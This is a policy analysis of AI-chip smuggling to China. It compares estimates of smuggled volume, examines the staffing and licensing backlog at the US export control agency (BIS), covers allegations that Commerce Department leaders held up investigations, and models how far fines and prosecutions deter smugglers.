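The estimates for individual years come from Epoch's comparison. The figure for 2025, from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, builds on the 2024 estimate by Grunewald and Fist.

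| Year and source | Chips | 90 percent range, chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch's chip counts are 24 to 30 percent higher than the others, while its figures for computing power are about 54 percent higher. Most of the extra gap in computing power comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch's researchers assumed fewer old A100s. For 2025, they assumed that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, partly because the Super Micro indictment described shipments of B200s. They could also use cases that became public only after the 2025 paper.

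The rough agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence that they are accurate than it would be if they were independent. All three rely at least partly on the same guess about sales per vendor, so an error in that guess would bias them all in the same direction.

### Trade records and missing chips

Customs data offer evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on journalists' investigations. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because smugglers have to hide the goods from Malaysian customs but have less to fear from declaring them in China, where selling the chips is legal.

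The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at $18,000 each, the price implied by Epoch's figures for the Super Micro servers. That many chips through one route would equal over a quarter of Epoch's total. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a dealer in Singapore who resells them to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

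Other trade figures are even more ambiguous. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building large data centres at the time, so a surge like this would have occurred even without smuggling.

Researchers who count only documented shipments get much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half of one percent of the Malaysian gap. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume". They must,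 because it counted only chips named in documents and would miss any shipped in a box labelled "adapters".

Seizures are similarly small. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers falsely declared as electric components. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch estimates for 2025, worth about $24 million a day, the shipment was about half a day's supply.

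A gap between chips sold and chips located is better evidence, because it concerns particular machines. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of those may have been in transit, in unopened boxes or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch's researchers were right to allow for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 having been diverted, but this one case can therefore add up to 111,000 H100-equivalents to their running total.

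### Chips in use by Chinese developers

Researchers don't know how much AI computing power China has in total, so they can't subtract lawful imports and domestic production to find how much was smuggled. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the data are opaque. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 at about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips, but that estimate relies on customs records, which smugglers falsify.

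Researchers can use a finished model to identify which chips its developer used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, examined the downloadable weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The researchers recovered traces of the weights' initial values, from before training, and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the previous generation. The researchers confirmed two of the six matches on physical Blackwell chips.

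This is good evidence that the developers had access to Blackwells. It also suggests, but does not prove, that they trained the models on them. It does not show how many chips they used or where the chips were, and Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) points to overseas data centres as another possible source. Chinese developers do use such data centres. Tom's Hardware described one company that took its data to Malaysia on hard drives and trained a model on rented servers there. Epoch's estimate excludes this kind of remote use, which US rules have often allowed, so finding Blackwell traces in more Chinese models would not by itself be a reason to raise the estimate.

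### A rough detection rate

Dividing the value of the smuggling charged in court by the estimated total gives a rough detection rate, though both numbers are uncertain. A broad count of the charged smuggling is about $3.0 billion, which includes the EarthMade servers, the Gatekeeper chips, the ALX shipments and everything that the front company in the Super Micro case bought. A narrower count, about $0.9 billion, limits the Super Micro servers to the $510 million that prosecutors specifically say were diverted, and the Gatekeeper chips to the 1,776 that probably reached China. The table converts the estimated total to dollars at $18,000 per H100-equivalent.

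| Estimated total through 2025 | Value | Detection rate, narrow count | Detection rate, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | $5.2 billion | 17% | 57% |
| 660,000 | $11.9 billion | 8% | 25% |
| 1.6 million | $28.8 billion | 3% | 10% |

The answer is therefore anywhere between 3 and 57 percent. The 25 percent in the middle row mostly reflects Epoch's own assumption, so it is little evidence that the assumption is right. Epoch's researchers got their total partly by dividing known cases by 25 percent, so dividing known cases by that total was likely to give a similar figure.

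The charged shipments also span several years, while the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips covers only 2024. Prosecutors have not published a yearly breakdown for the Super Micro servers. Dividing the broad count by the value of those 140,000 chips, about $3.5 billion at $25,000 per H100, would give a detection rate of 86 percent, which would be badly misleading because much of the smuggling in the count took place in other years. Cases about 2025 will also keep reaching court, and each one will raise that year's detection rate even though the amount of smuggling hasn't changed.

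Detection here includes cases that investigators learned about long after the chips had gone. Most of the value in both counts comes from servers that prosecutors say reached China or were on their way there before anyone was charged. Agents physically stopped a much smaller share.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia long maintained that there was "no evidence of chip diversion" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

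Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of misleading investors and the public. Huang replied, "It was not a lie" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

That defence concerns what Nvidia knew about its own customers, and it may be true. The general denial was hard to sustain well before the hearing, because Hsu's guilty plea in the Gatekeeper case had been public for a year. The testimony adds little to the estimates, since the published accounts of it include no figure for smuggled chips. Nvidia could probably produce a better estimate than any outside researcher, because it knows what it sold, has inspected some customers' sites, and now has a tool, Fleet Intelligence,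 that Huang said helps detect smuggling.

### Data that would narrow the range

A register of serial numbers would be the most useful addition. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report to BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location within three months, if a foreign place or company is involved. Each report would list the chips' serial numbers, their new owner and address, and any losses. BIS could then see which chips had no plausible owner. The threshold would miss the vendors who sell a few dozen chips a month, and a purchase like Hsu's from Lenovo would look domestic. Starting the register with the manufacturers' own lists of every chip sold, including in the United States, would close part of that gap.

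A register shows only what owners report, so someone has to check it. BIS's existing checks are a poor guide to the total because officers tend to visit companies they already suspect. Random checks would avoid this bias. Suppose the register listed 50,000 eight-chip servers in Southeast Asia, and inspectors looked for 400 chosen at random and could not find 40. They could say with 95 percent confidence that between 7 and 13 percent of all the servers were missing, or 28,000 to 52,000 chips. The top of that range is less than twice the bottom, compared with more than five times for Epoch's range. In practice servers tend to disappear in batches, so inspectors would need to visit many sites to get this precision.

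Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes the same swapping of serial numbers before announced visits that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. To detect this, inspectors would have to arrive unannounced and switch on some of the machines. They should also report refused visits separately instead of leaving them out.

Investigators could use serial numbers to estimate the detection rate without knowing how many chips are smuggled in total. If agents recorded the numbers on 200 smuggled chips for sale in China, and 50 of them came from schemes that investigators already knew about, the detection rate would be about 25 percent. The sample would have to be reasonably typical of smuggled chips, which is difficult when the largest buyers never use the open market. But this estimate would be based on data about chips, and would replace the rate borrowed from tax evasion.

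## Does the US export control agency have the staff, money and freedom to enforce?

Random inspections and a chip register would need staff, and BIS is a small agency. It has more money and enforcement staff than it did ten years ago, and its end-use checks have grown about as fast as that staff, so more money does seem to lead to more enforcement. But two problems in 2025 don't appear to come simply from a shortage of money: BIS processed a fifth fewer licences than its recent average on a roughly level budget, and former officials allege that chip investigations stalled under their superiors.

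### Where the new positions went

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *EXPORT CONTROLS* (2025) lists 403 funded positions at BIS in fiscal year 2013 and 585 in fiscal year 2024. More than half of the increase went to an office that has little to do with exports. That office keeps risky foreign technology, such as Chinese hardware and software in internet-connected cars, out of the United States.

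| Part of BIS | Positions, 2013 | Positions, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and rule-writing | 217 | 218 |
| Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Technology supply chain office, new in 2022 | 0 | 104 |
| Management and other | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 403 | 585 |

The enforcement row includes the special agents who investigate violations and the analysts who look for suspicious buyers and shipments. The licensing row includes the officers who review applications, the engineers who judge whether a product is controlled, and the people who draft the rules. GAO's totals do not separate these jobs, so they can't show how many BIS employees could tell a working AI server from a dummy.

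BIS's licensing staff hardly grew between 2013 and 2023, while the number of licence applications it processed each year rose from 24,782 to 37,943. The annual load per licensing position rose from about 114 applications to 174. Applications have probably also become harder to review, since reviewers now have to consider shell companies, Chinese parent companies and remote users.

BIS's budget grew faster than its staff. Its annual appropriation roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, to about $190 million, a rise of 52 percent after inflation. Congress appropriated $235 million for 2026. The administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more enforcement agents.

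The 2027 figures are only a request, and Congress granted much less than the president requested for 2026. Peters told the House subcommittee in February that the 2026 request would have raised enforcement funding by 123 percent. That would have brought it from $87 million in 2025 to about $194 million. But Congress gave the whole bureau only about $45 million more for 2026 than it had in 2024. Even if enforcement had received all of that, its budget would have risen by about half. Peters thanked Congress for the increase and added that "our resources are spread thin".

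### Hiring agents while others leave

The 290 additional agents would outnumber the enforcement arm's entire 2024 staff, including analysts and managers. Hiring that many people would be hard even for an agency with a stable workforce, and staff turnover at BIS was about 19 percent in 2025. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* lists staff losses among the reasons for delays in chip exports.

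At the end of fiscal 2024, BIS had 533 staff and 52 vacant positions. To reach 1,077 staff within a year, it would need to hire 544 more people, plus about 101 replacements if 19 percent of the original staff left that year. The total of about 645 hires is more than the bureau's 2024 staff, and new agents need months of training before they can run a case.

The turnover rate also doesn't reflect how hard each person is to replace. In spring 2025, superiors pushed out Matthew Borman, who had been one of the most influential export control officials for decades. Kevin Kurland left that December after 28 years at BIS, and a former acting director of its investigations office went to work for Caterpillar, the machinery maker. Marine Link reported in summer 2025 that the bureau had lost other staff through buyouts and resignations. An agent who has worked on smuggling for twenty years may recognise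 a freight forwarder's name from an old case, while a recruit would have to search for it in a database that may not include the case.

It is also unclear how BIS decides how many staff to request. GAO found that the bureau last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016. The plan was supposed to guide budgets up to 2022, but it no longer appeared in BIS's requests after 2017. By the time the auditors asked about it, the employees who had worked on it had left. BIS officials said that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

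BIS showed GAO a newer assessment, from March 2024, that called for more enforcement and technical experts. BIS said it had calculated the numbers with a staffing model, but when GAO asked for the underlying analysis, the material BIS provided did not include the model. Commerce has since agreed to make a proper plan, and the 2027 request may be based on better analysis than GAO saw. Until BIS publishes that analysis, outsiders have no good way to judge whether 290 agents is the right number.

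### How far the end-use checks reach

BIS carried out 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013. Officers make some of these visits before BIS decides on a licence, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and others after the goods have shipped. Checks rose by 46 percent and enforcement positions by 44 percent over nearly the same period, so BIS did about six checks per position at both the start and the end. This is fairly good evidence that more staff would bring more checks. These figures don't measure the quality of the checks, since a check counts as completed even if the inspector mistakes dummies for real equipment.

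In 2023, BIS made about one check for every 25 licence applications. The share of exports it inspects must be far smaller, because one licence can cover many shipments and most exports don't need a licence. The checks cover everything that BIS controls, including radars and firearms, and the share that involves AI chips is unknown.

In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers at American embassies and consulates, and one, in Singapore, covered Southeast Asia. If these officers had done all 1,509 checks themselves, each would have done about 125 a year, or one every two working days. They have help from other embassy staff and from agents who fly in from the United States. Still, a schedule like that leaves time to visit an office and look at some papers, but little time to open crates.

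The workload looks even worse when measured in chips. The 136,000 Nvidia chips that Megaspeed imported would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. Even at an optimistic ten minutes to open, switch on and identify each server, the officer in Singapore would need about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, to check this one customer.

Random sampling would take much less staff time. At the same speed, an officer could test the 400 servers in the earlier example in 67 hours, or less than two weeks of work. A sampling programme would therefore need a modest number of officers with good access more than hundreds of new agents in the United States.

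### When the host government cooperates, and when it doesn't

Access depends on the host government, and Singapore's has been fairly helpful. During the joint check on Megaspeed in June 2025, American and Singaporean officials also interviewed its chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police and customs officers had been investigating the company since February 2025.

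Their investigation shows the limits of what even a willing partner can do. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) explains that it concerned false declarations in the purchase of servers, an offence under Singapore's own law. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that the chief executive had committed an offence. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, and they issued a warning and barred her from returning. These findings do not settle whether anyone broke American law. Investigators would also have needed Malaysia's help to trace the servers.

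If a host government stalls a visit to a company, BIS's main recourse is to move that company onto the Unverified List and then towards the Entity List. The threat of an Entity List designation only works if BIS still adds companies to that list. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a July 2026 letter that BIS had made no additions since 9 October 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). It had added 465 entries in 2023. Warren also cited a Reuters report that BIS had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks.

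Warren is a Democrat and a critic of the administration, but the absence of new listings is easy to confirm because BIS has to publish them. A foreign company that put off inspectors in early 2026 could reasonably have guessed that it would face little consequence. The pause came while Washington was trying to keep a trade truce with China, so a staff shortage is an unlikely explanation.

### Longer waits for licences

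The average licence application took 62 days in 2025, compared with 38 in 2023, according to the same letter. BIS processed 30,500 applications, 20 percent fewer than the average for 2019 to 2023. These two numbers give a rough estimate of how many applications were waiting at any one time, since the size of a steady queue is the daily rate multiplied by the average wait:

2023: (37,943 ÷ 365) × 38 days ≈ 3,950 applications

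2025: (30,500 ÷ 365) × 62 days ≈ 5,200 applications

The queue therefore grew by nearly a third, although fewer applications were getting through. The real increase was probably larger, because the average wait includes only applications that BIS has finished processing. Warren cites reports that BIS has held others indefinitely, although the law requires it to decide them or refer them to the president within 90 days.

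Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to staff losses and a lack of policy direction as causes of the licensing delays. Warren's letter cites reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, may be holding up applications by going through large numbers of documents himself. The published accounts don't describe more careful checking of buyers, which could justify longer reviews. In the case of Nvidia's H20 chip, the delay continued after the policy decision had been made. The government told the company in July 2025 that it would grant licences to sell the chip in China, and Marine Link reported some time later that none had arrived.

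The new five-country licence requirement is useful only if somebody checks that the buyer named in each application exists and has a building with enough power for the servers. If the new applications join a queue of 5,000, either honest customers will wait months or reviewers will approve sales after a quick look. Neither would do much to stop smuggling, and long waits could send some customers to resellers who have chips in stock and ask fewer questions.

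### Reports that reviewers can't find

BIS shares licensing decisions with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and GAO found that they don't all see the same file. BIS handles applications in its own unclassified system but sends them to the other departments through the Defense Department's classified system. It stores supporting reports on a classified website and sends further documents by classified email before meetings about disputed cases.

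When BIS has doubts about a foreign buyer, an analyst may write a "bona fides" report on the risk of dealing with the company. The report goes onto a classified website that only a limited number of people at the Defense and Energy departments can open. BIS doesn't attach it to the application in the system those departments use, so a reviewer at Energy may recommend a sale without knowing about the warning.

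Some officials told GAO that they had at times recommended refusal just to start the formal dispute process, because everyone then receives the full information. This extra step presumably adds to the waiting times.

The auditors also heard that BIS had removed conditions from licences without telling the departments that had asked for them. Defense officials named seven licences, and had learned of the changes by accident while looking up old licences as precedents. BIS said it had removed conditions from five of the seven because the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the sale. BIS may well be right, but inspectors check a buyer against the conditions in its licence, so the departments need to know which conditions remain.

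BIS agreed that better links between the systems would help, and its 2025 budget request included $3.5 million, less than 2 percent of its annual budget, to start modernising them. Few other weaknesses in the chip controls look as cheap to fix, although connecting classified and unclassified computers usually costs more than first estimated.

### Did superiors hold up investigations?

An agency with enough agents and good data can still fail if its leaders don't want certain cases to go forward. Former officials say this happened at Commerce in 2025. Most of them spoke anonymously, and the department denies it.

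The first detailed account concerned Megaspeed and came from the New York Times on 9 November 2026. The report, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), described an email in which Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, asked Commerce investigators about the inquiry and said that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Investigators often speak to companies during a case, but according to the Times, these investigators were alarmed that a company with an interest in the outcome had invoked their boss's name. Some thought that Kessler's contact with Nvidia might have tainted the case, and it moved to the Justice Department.

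A week later, a joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) instead presented the transfer as the next step after the site visit in Singapore. 黃 (2026) reports in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that Commerce officials have also said senior staff did not tell investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfere in the case. The department says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

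The two versions are compatible on most points. A case can move to the Justice Department because it has become serious, because someone wants to protect it from a conflict of interest, or both. The dates don't show why this one moved. Public Trust Tracker dates Teter's email to August 2025, after the visit to Megaspeed, while the Times reports that the Commerce inquiry stopped late in the year. If the email caused the transfer, it seems to have taken a few months.

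CBS News has reported broader allegations. Its *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), from 16 November, quoted former officials who described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and alleged failures to act on evidence of smuggling. On 3 December, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that interference by Lutnick and others had frustrated investigators so much that they began taking cases to the FBI. According to the CBS report, as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. One former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip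 smuggling* (2026) noted that Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false".

Some public evidence suggests that investigations didn't stop completely. BIS agents ran the undercover operation at the New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and US officials inspected the alleged buyer of the Super Micro servers that December. According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. But these six investigations don't disprove the claim that dozens of others stalled, because stalled cases don't produce indictments. Some of the six may also have moved forward because the FBI was involved.

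Commerce's treatment of Megaspeed outside the criminal case is firmer evidence of its reluctance. It put the company on its trade blacklist in November 2026, about 17 months after the joint visit in Singapore. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his own department, the State and War Departments and the US Trade Representative had supported this step for months, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). Bessent and Lutnick serve in the same cabinet, so partisan hostility can't explain the complaint, though rivalry between departments might. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, makes the same accusation more sharply and says that Megaspeed could keep acquiring advanced chips after Commerce suspended its inquiry. Commerce may have had a good reason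 to wait, such as avoiding alerting suspects during a criminal investigation, but it would have to explain why the other departments didn't share that concern.

Lutnick is due to answer questions about this on 17 December 2026. The Senate Banking Committee had invited him to a public hearing on 10 December, but he will instead give a sworn, transcribed interview, reportedly behind closed doors (Stanciuc, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*, 2026). Cantwell wants the Senate Banking and Commerce Committees to hold a joint public hearing on the same day (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, 2026). A closed interview could still be useful if the Banking Committee publishes the transcript, since investigators and former officials could then compare Lutnick's answers with what they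 saw. House Democrats are also asking whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, affected his decisions on chip exports.

If Commerce has been blocking cases, moving them to the FBI only partly solves the problem. The FBI has far more agents and can gather evidence for a prosecution, but BIS holds the licence files, sends the officers who do end-use checks and runs the Entity List. A criminal case may take two or three years to reach a courtroom. BIS could cut off a suspicious buyer much sooner, if its leaders agreed to.

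Prosecutors must also contend with the administration's signals about the controls. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* that the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls". Liz Cannon, who ran BIS's technology supply chain office and earlier supervised export control prosecutions, suggested that prosecutors might have to call a licensing officer as a witness to address the president's comments about chip sales. An agent deciding which case to spend the next two years on is likely to hear the same messages.

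### Is money the main limit?

Peters argues that more money is needed because the volume and complexity of violations "plainly outpace our current resources". This is convincing for inspections abroad. A dozen officers can't monitor a trade worth tens of billions of dollars, and the steady rate of six checks per enforcement position suggests that BIS would use new staff to do more checks.

A lack of money explains much less of what went wrong in 2025. Congress kept BIS's budget roughly level that year, yet waiting times rose by more than half from their 2023 level. The bureau will need years to rebuild the experience it lost when staff left, even if it can fund their replacements immediately. The long pause in Entity List additions is even harder to attribute to the budget. Reviewing a company takes some work, but BIS made 465 additions in 2023 with an enforcement arm of around 250 people.

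Better data, such as a register of serial numbers or alerts from chips that have left their declared country, would make each officer more effective. Without it, a good part of the money for 290 agents would pay for searching. Technical expertise is a smaller constraint, at least for chips, because an inspector needs only some training, not an engineering degree, to recognise a dummy server.

How much political will matters depends on how much of the former officials' account is true. If it is mostly true, doubling the budget would do little for the largest cases, because the new agents would send their findings to the same superiors. If it is mostly false, Congress has been slow to fund an agency that was doing its best. The administration's own requests for large budget increases fit the second possibility, but leaders can want a bigger agency and still prefer that it leave a particular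 company alone.

BIS could provide much of the missing evidence without naming suspects. For each quarter since the start of 2024, it could report how many chip investigations it opened, how many it closed, how many it passed to the FBI or the Justice Department, and how long the rest had gone without a new investigative step. If dozens of cases did stop in 2025, those idle periods would be much longer from then on. Congress could make such a report a condition of the agency's 2027 funding.

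## Do prosecutions and fines deter smugglers?

American law allows severe penalties for smuggling AI chips, but they threaten some people much more than others. A fine of twice a shipment's value is a serious threat to a server maker in California, but a shell company in Houston has almost nothing to lose, and its funders may live in China.

### Maximum penalties and the proof they require

A person who wilfully breaks the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the chip controls, faces up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors can also charge smuggling, which carries up to ten. The Justice Department used both kinds of charge in Operation Gatekeeper. Benlin Yuan faces up to 20 years for conspiring to break the export control law, and Fanyue Gong faces up to ten for conspiring to smuggle.

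Peters's testimony *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) says that in civil cases BIS can fine a violator about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Peters called this too low to deter and compared it with the $1.2 million fine available for illegal arms exports. The flat amount hardly matters for AI chips, because twice the value is higher for any shipment worth more than $187,000, and a single eight-chip server usually costs more than that. Hsu's first order from Lenovo, at $10.8 million, could in principle bring a fine of $21.6 million. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in US exports, which could ruin a server maker but would have little effect on a shell company.

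To convict someone of a crime, prosecutors must show wilfulness, which broadly means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. False shipping papers and incriminating text messages can help prove this. BIS can fine an exporter without proving wilfulness. But a company that sells chips to an American buyer, who then smuggles them out, has generally broken the rules only if it knew, or had reason to know, where they were going. The regulations count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. However, Grunewald (2025) wrote in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that BIS was reportedly reluctant to fine companies without evidence of positive knowledge.

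### Few chip cases have finished

Too few chip-smuggling cases have finished to show what sentence a smuggler should expect. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counted eleven people charged and two guilty pleas in four cases by late November 2026. Hsu pleaded guilty in what Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) described as the first case of its kind. He faced up to ten years for smuggling and five for export violations, but Covering Katy reported that he had agreed to cooperate and could get a shorter sentence. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but it is unclear whether he has been sentenced. Willy Sun, the broker in the Super Micro case, won't be sentenced until September 2027.

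Smugglers' clearest losses so far are the chips. Agents in Operation Gatekeeper seized more than $50 million worth, nearly a third of the $160 million total in the case. In the Florida case, the Department of Justice's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology* says the government will seek forfeiture of the 50 H200s that never left the United States. The 400 A100s had already gone to China. Hsu's company could be fined up to twice its gross gain and put on probation, but neither penalty would have much effect on a company with virtually no assets.

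### BIS's largest recent fines

BIS has collected far larger sums from established companies, but its two best-known recent settlements did not concern smuggled AI chips. Cadence Design Systems sells chip-design software. One of its Chinese customers was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS said Cadence had "reason to know" this. Cadence's lawyers noticed the warning signs and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to an associated business. In July 2025, Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and agreed to penalties and forfeitures totaling $140 million.

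Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over shipments to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the shipments' value of about $126 million. According to Kharon (2026), a company that researches sanctions risks, Applied feared losing up to $1 billion a year in business while it waited for a licence. Applied moved the final assembly of some machines to South Korea and wrongly concluded that this made them foreign products outside the American rules.

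The smaller cases have even less in common with smuggling. Bosch paid about $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and software from Germany, and BIS blamed a compliance team that was too small to deal with a new rule. Coastal PVA, a Californian supplier of brushes used in chip factories, paid a little over $1.5 million for sales to SMIC. One of its executives had told BIS that the company didn't know these sales were prohibited.

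A fine can't deter a company from a violation it doesn't know it is committing, though it can usefully persuade other companies to hire an export lawyer. That effect is weak evidence that fines would stop people who put false labels on chips, since those people already know the law.

Peters also points out that enforcement earns more than it costs. In fiscal year 2025 BIS's enforcement arm generated $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures, about three times its budget. If those figures include the whole Cadence settlement, it made up about half of the total. A typical year brings in much less, with a median of $29 million since fiscal 2011, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief*.

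### When smuggling stops paying

Economists usually treat deterrence as a bet. Count the value of a shipment as 1, and let m be the smuggler's profit if it gets through. A smuggler who is caught loses the goods and pays a fine f, also measured against the shipment's value. If the chance of being caught is p, the average result is:

(1 − p) × m − p × (1 + f)

This falls below zero, and smuggling stops paying, when:

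p > m ÷ (1 + m + f)

If a smuggler's profit is half the shipment's value and the fine is the civil maximum of twice its value, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 3.5, so catching about 14 percent of shipments, or one in seven, would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the profit, which is poorly known. Epoch AI's resale prices would make m as high as 1 before the costs of freight and middlemen, while those that Grunewald and Fist found would put it closer to 0.1. The result also depends on whether the government seizes the goods, collects the fine, does both or does neither. If a smuggler has sold the chips before being charged, only the fine counts, and the threshold becomes m ÷ f.

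| What happens to a smuggler who is caught | Threshold, 10% profit | Threshold, 50% profit | Threshold, 100% profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the goods and pays twice their value | 3% | 14% | 25% |
| Loses the goods, pays no fine | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| Has sold the goods, pays twice their value | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Has sold the goods, pays no fine | None | None | None |

The bottom row has no threshold because being caught costs the smuggler no money, however often it happens. The rough detection rate of 3 to 57 percent is less encouraging than it looks because it mostly reflects smugglers who had already shipped their chips, which puts them in the lower half of the table.

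Raising the maximum fine has a similar limitation, because it would not affect smugglers who never pay. For a smuggler who loses the goods and pays, a fine of four times the value would lower the threshold in the middle column from 14 to 9 percent.

### Shell companies, distant buyers and late charges

Even a seizure may not hurt the person who is caught. Chinese companies funded Hsu's purchases, so much of the loss on the seized chips would have fallen on them. A broker in that position risks losing a fee and spending some years in prison. Suppose the fee is 2 percent of a $160 million scheme, or $3.2 million, and the broker would give up $10 million to avoid prison. The job stops being worth it once the chance of prison exceeds 3.2 ÷ 13.2, or about 24 percent. The numbers are invented, but most of the deterrence here clearly comes from prison, and the financier can respond by offering a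 larger fee.

Prison is a weaker threat to people outside the United States. Steven Chang of Super Micro, for example, is still at large in Taiwan. Grunewald notes that many smugglers appear to use small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia, which may not have the money to pay a fine, and that collecting one may require the local government's help. Local governments sometimes act. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million, and prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine people, but these governments decide which cases to bring, under their own laws.

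A buyer with enough money can also pay smugglers to take the risk. Rearranging the formula gives the profit that makes smuggling worthwhile at a given chance of being caught:

m = p × (1 + f) ÷ (1 − p)

If agents caught 30 percent of shipments, seized the goods and collected the maximum fine every time, smugglers would need a profit of about 130 percent on the shipments that got through to break even. A Chinese company that had no other source of Blackwell chips might pay enough to cover that, and a state buyer like the one Greg Lui allegedly supplied might pay more. Enforcement raises the price for such buyers and probably reduces the number of chips they can afford, but it doesn't stop the trade.

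Delay weakens the threat further. About three years passed between Lui's first alleged exports and his arrest. A smuggler who discounts money by a fifth for each year of delay would treat a fine of twice the shipment's value, paid three years later, as roughly equal to the shipment's value now. With a 50 percent profit and the goods already sold, the chance of a fine needed to deter the smuggler would rise from 25 percent to about half. Three years also gives smugglers time to move their money before a fine can be collected.

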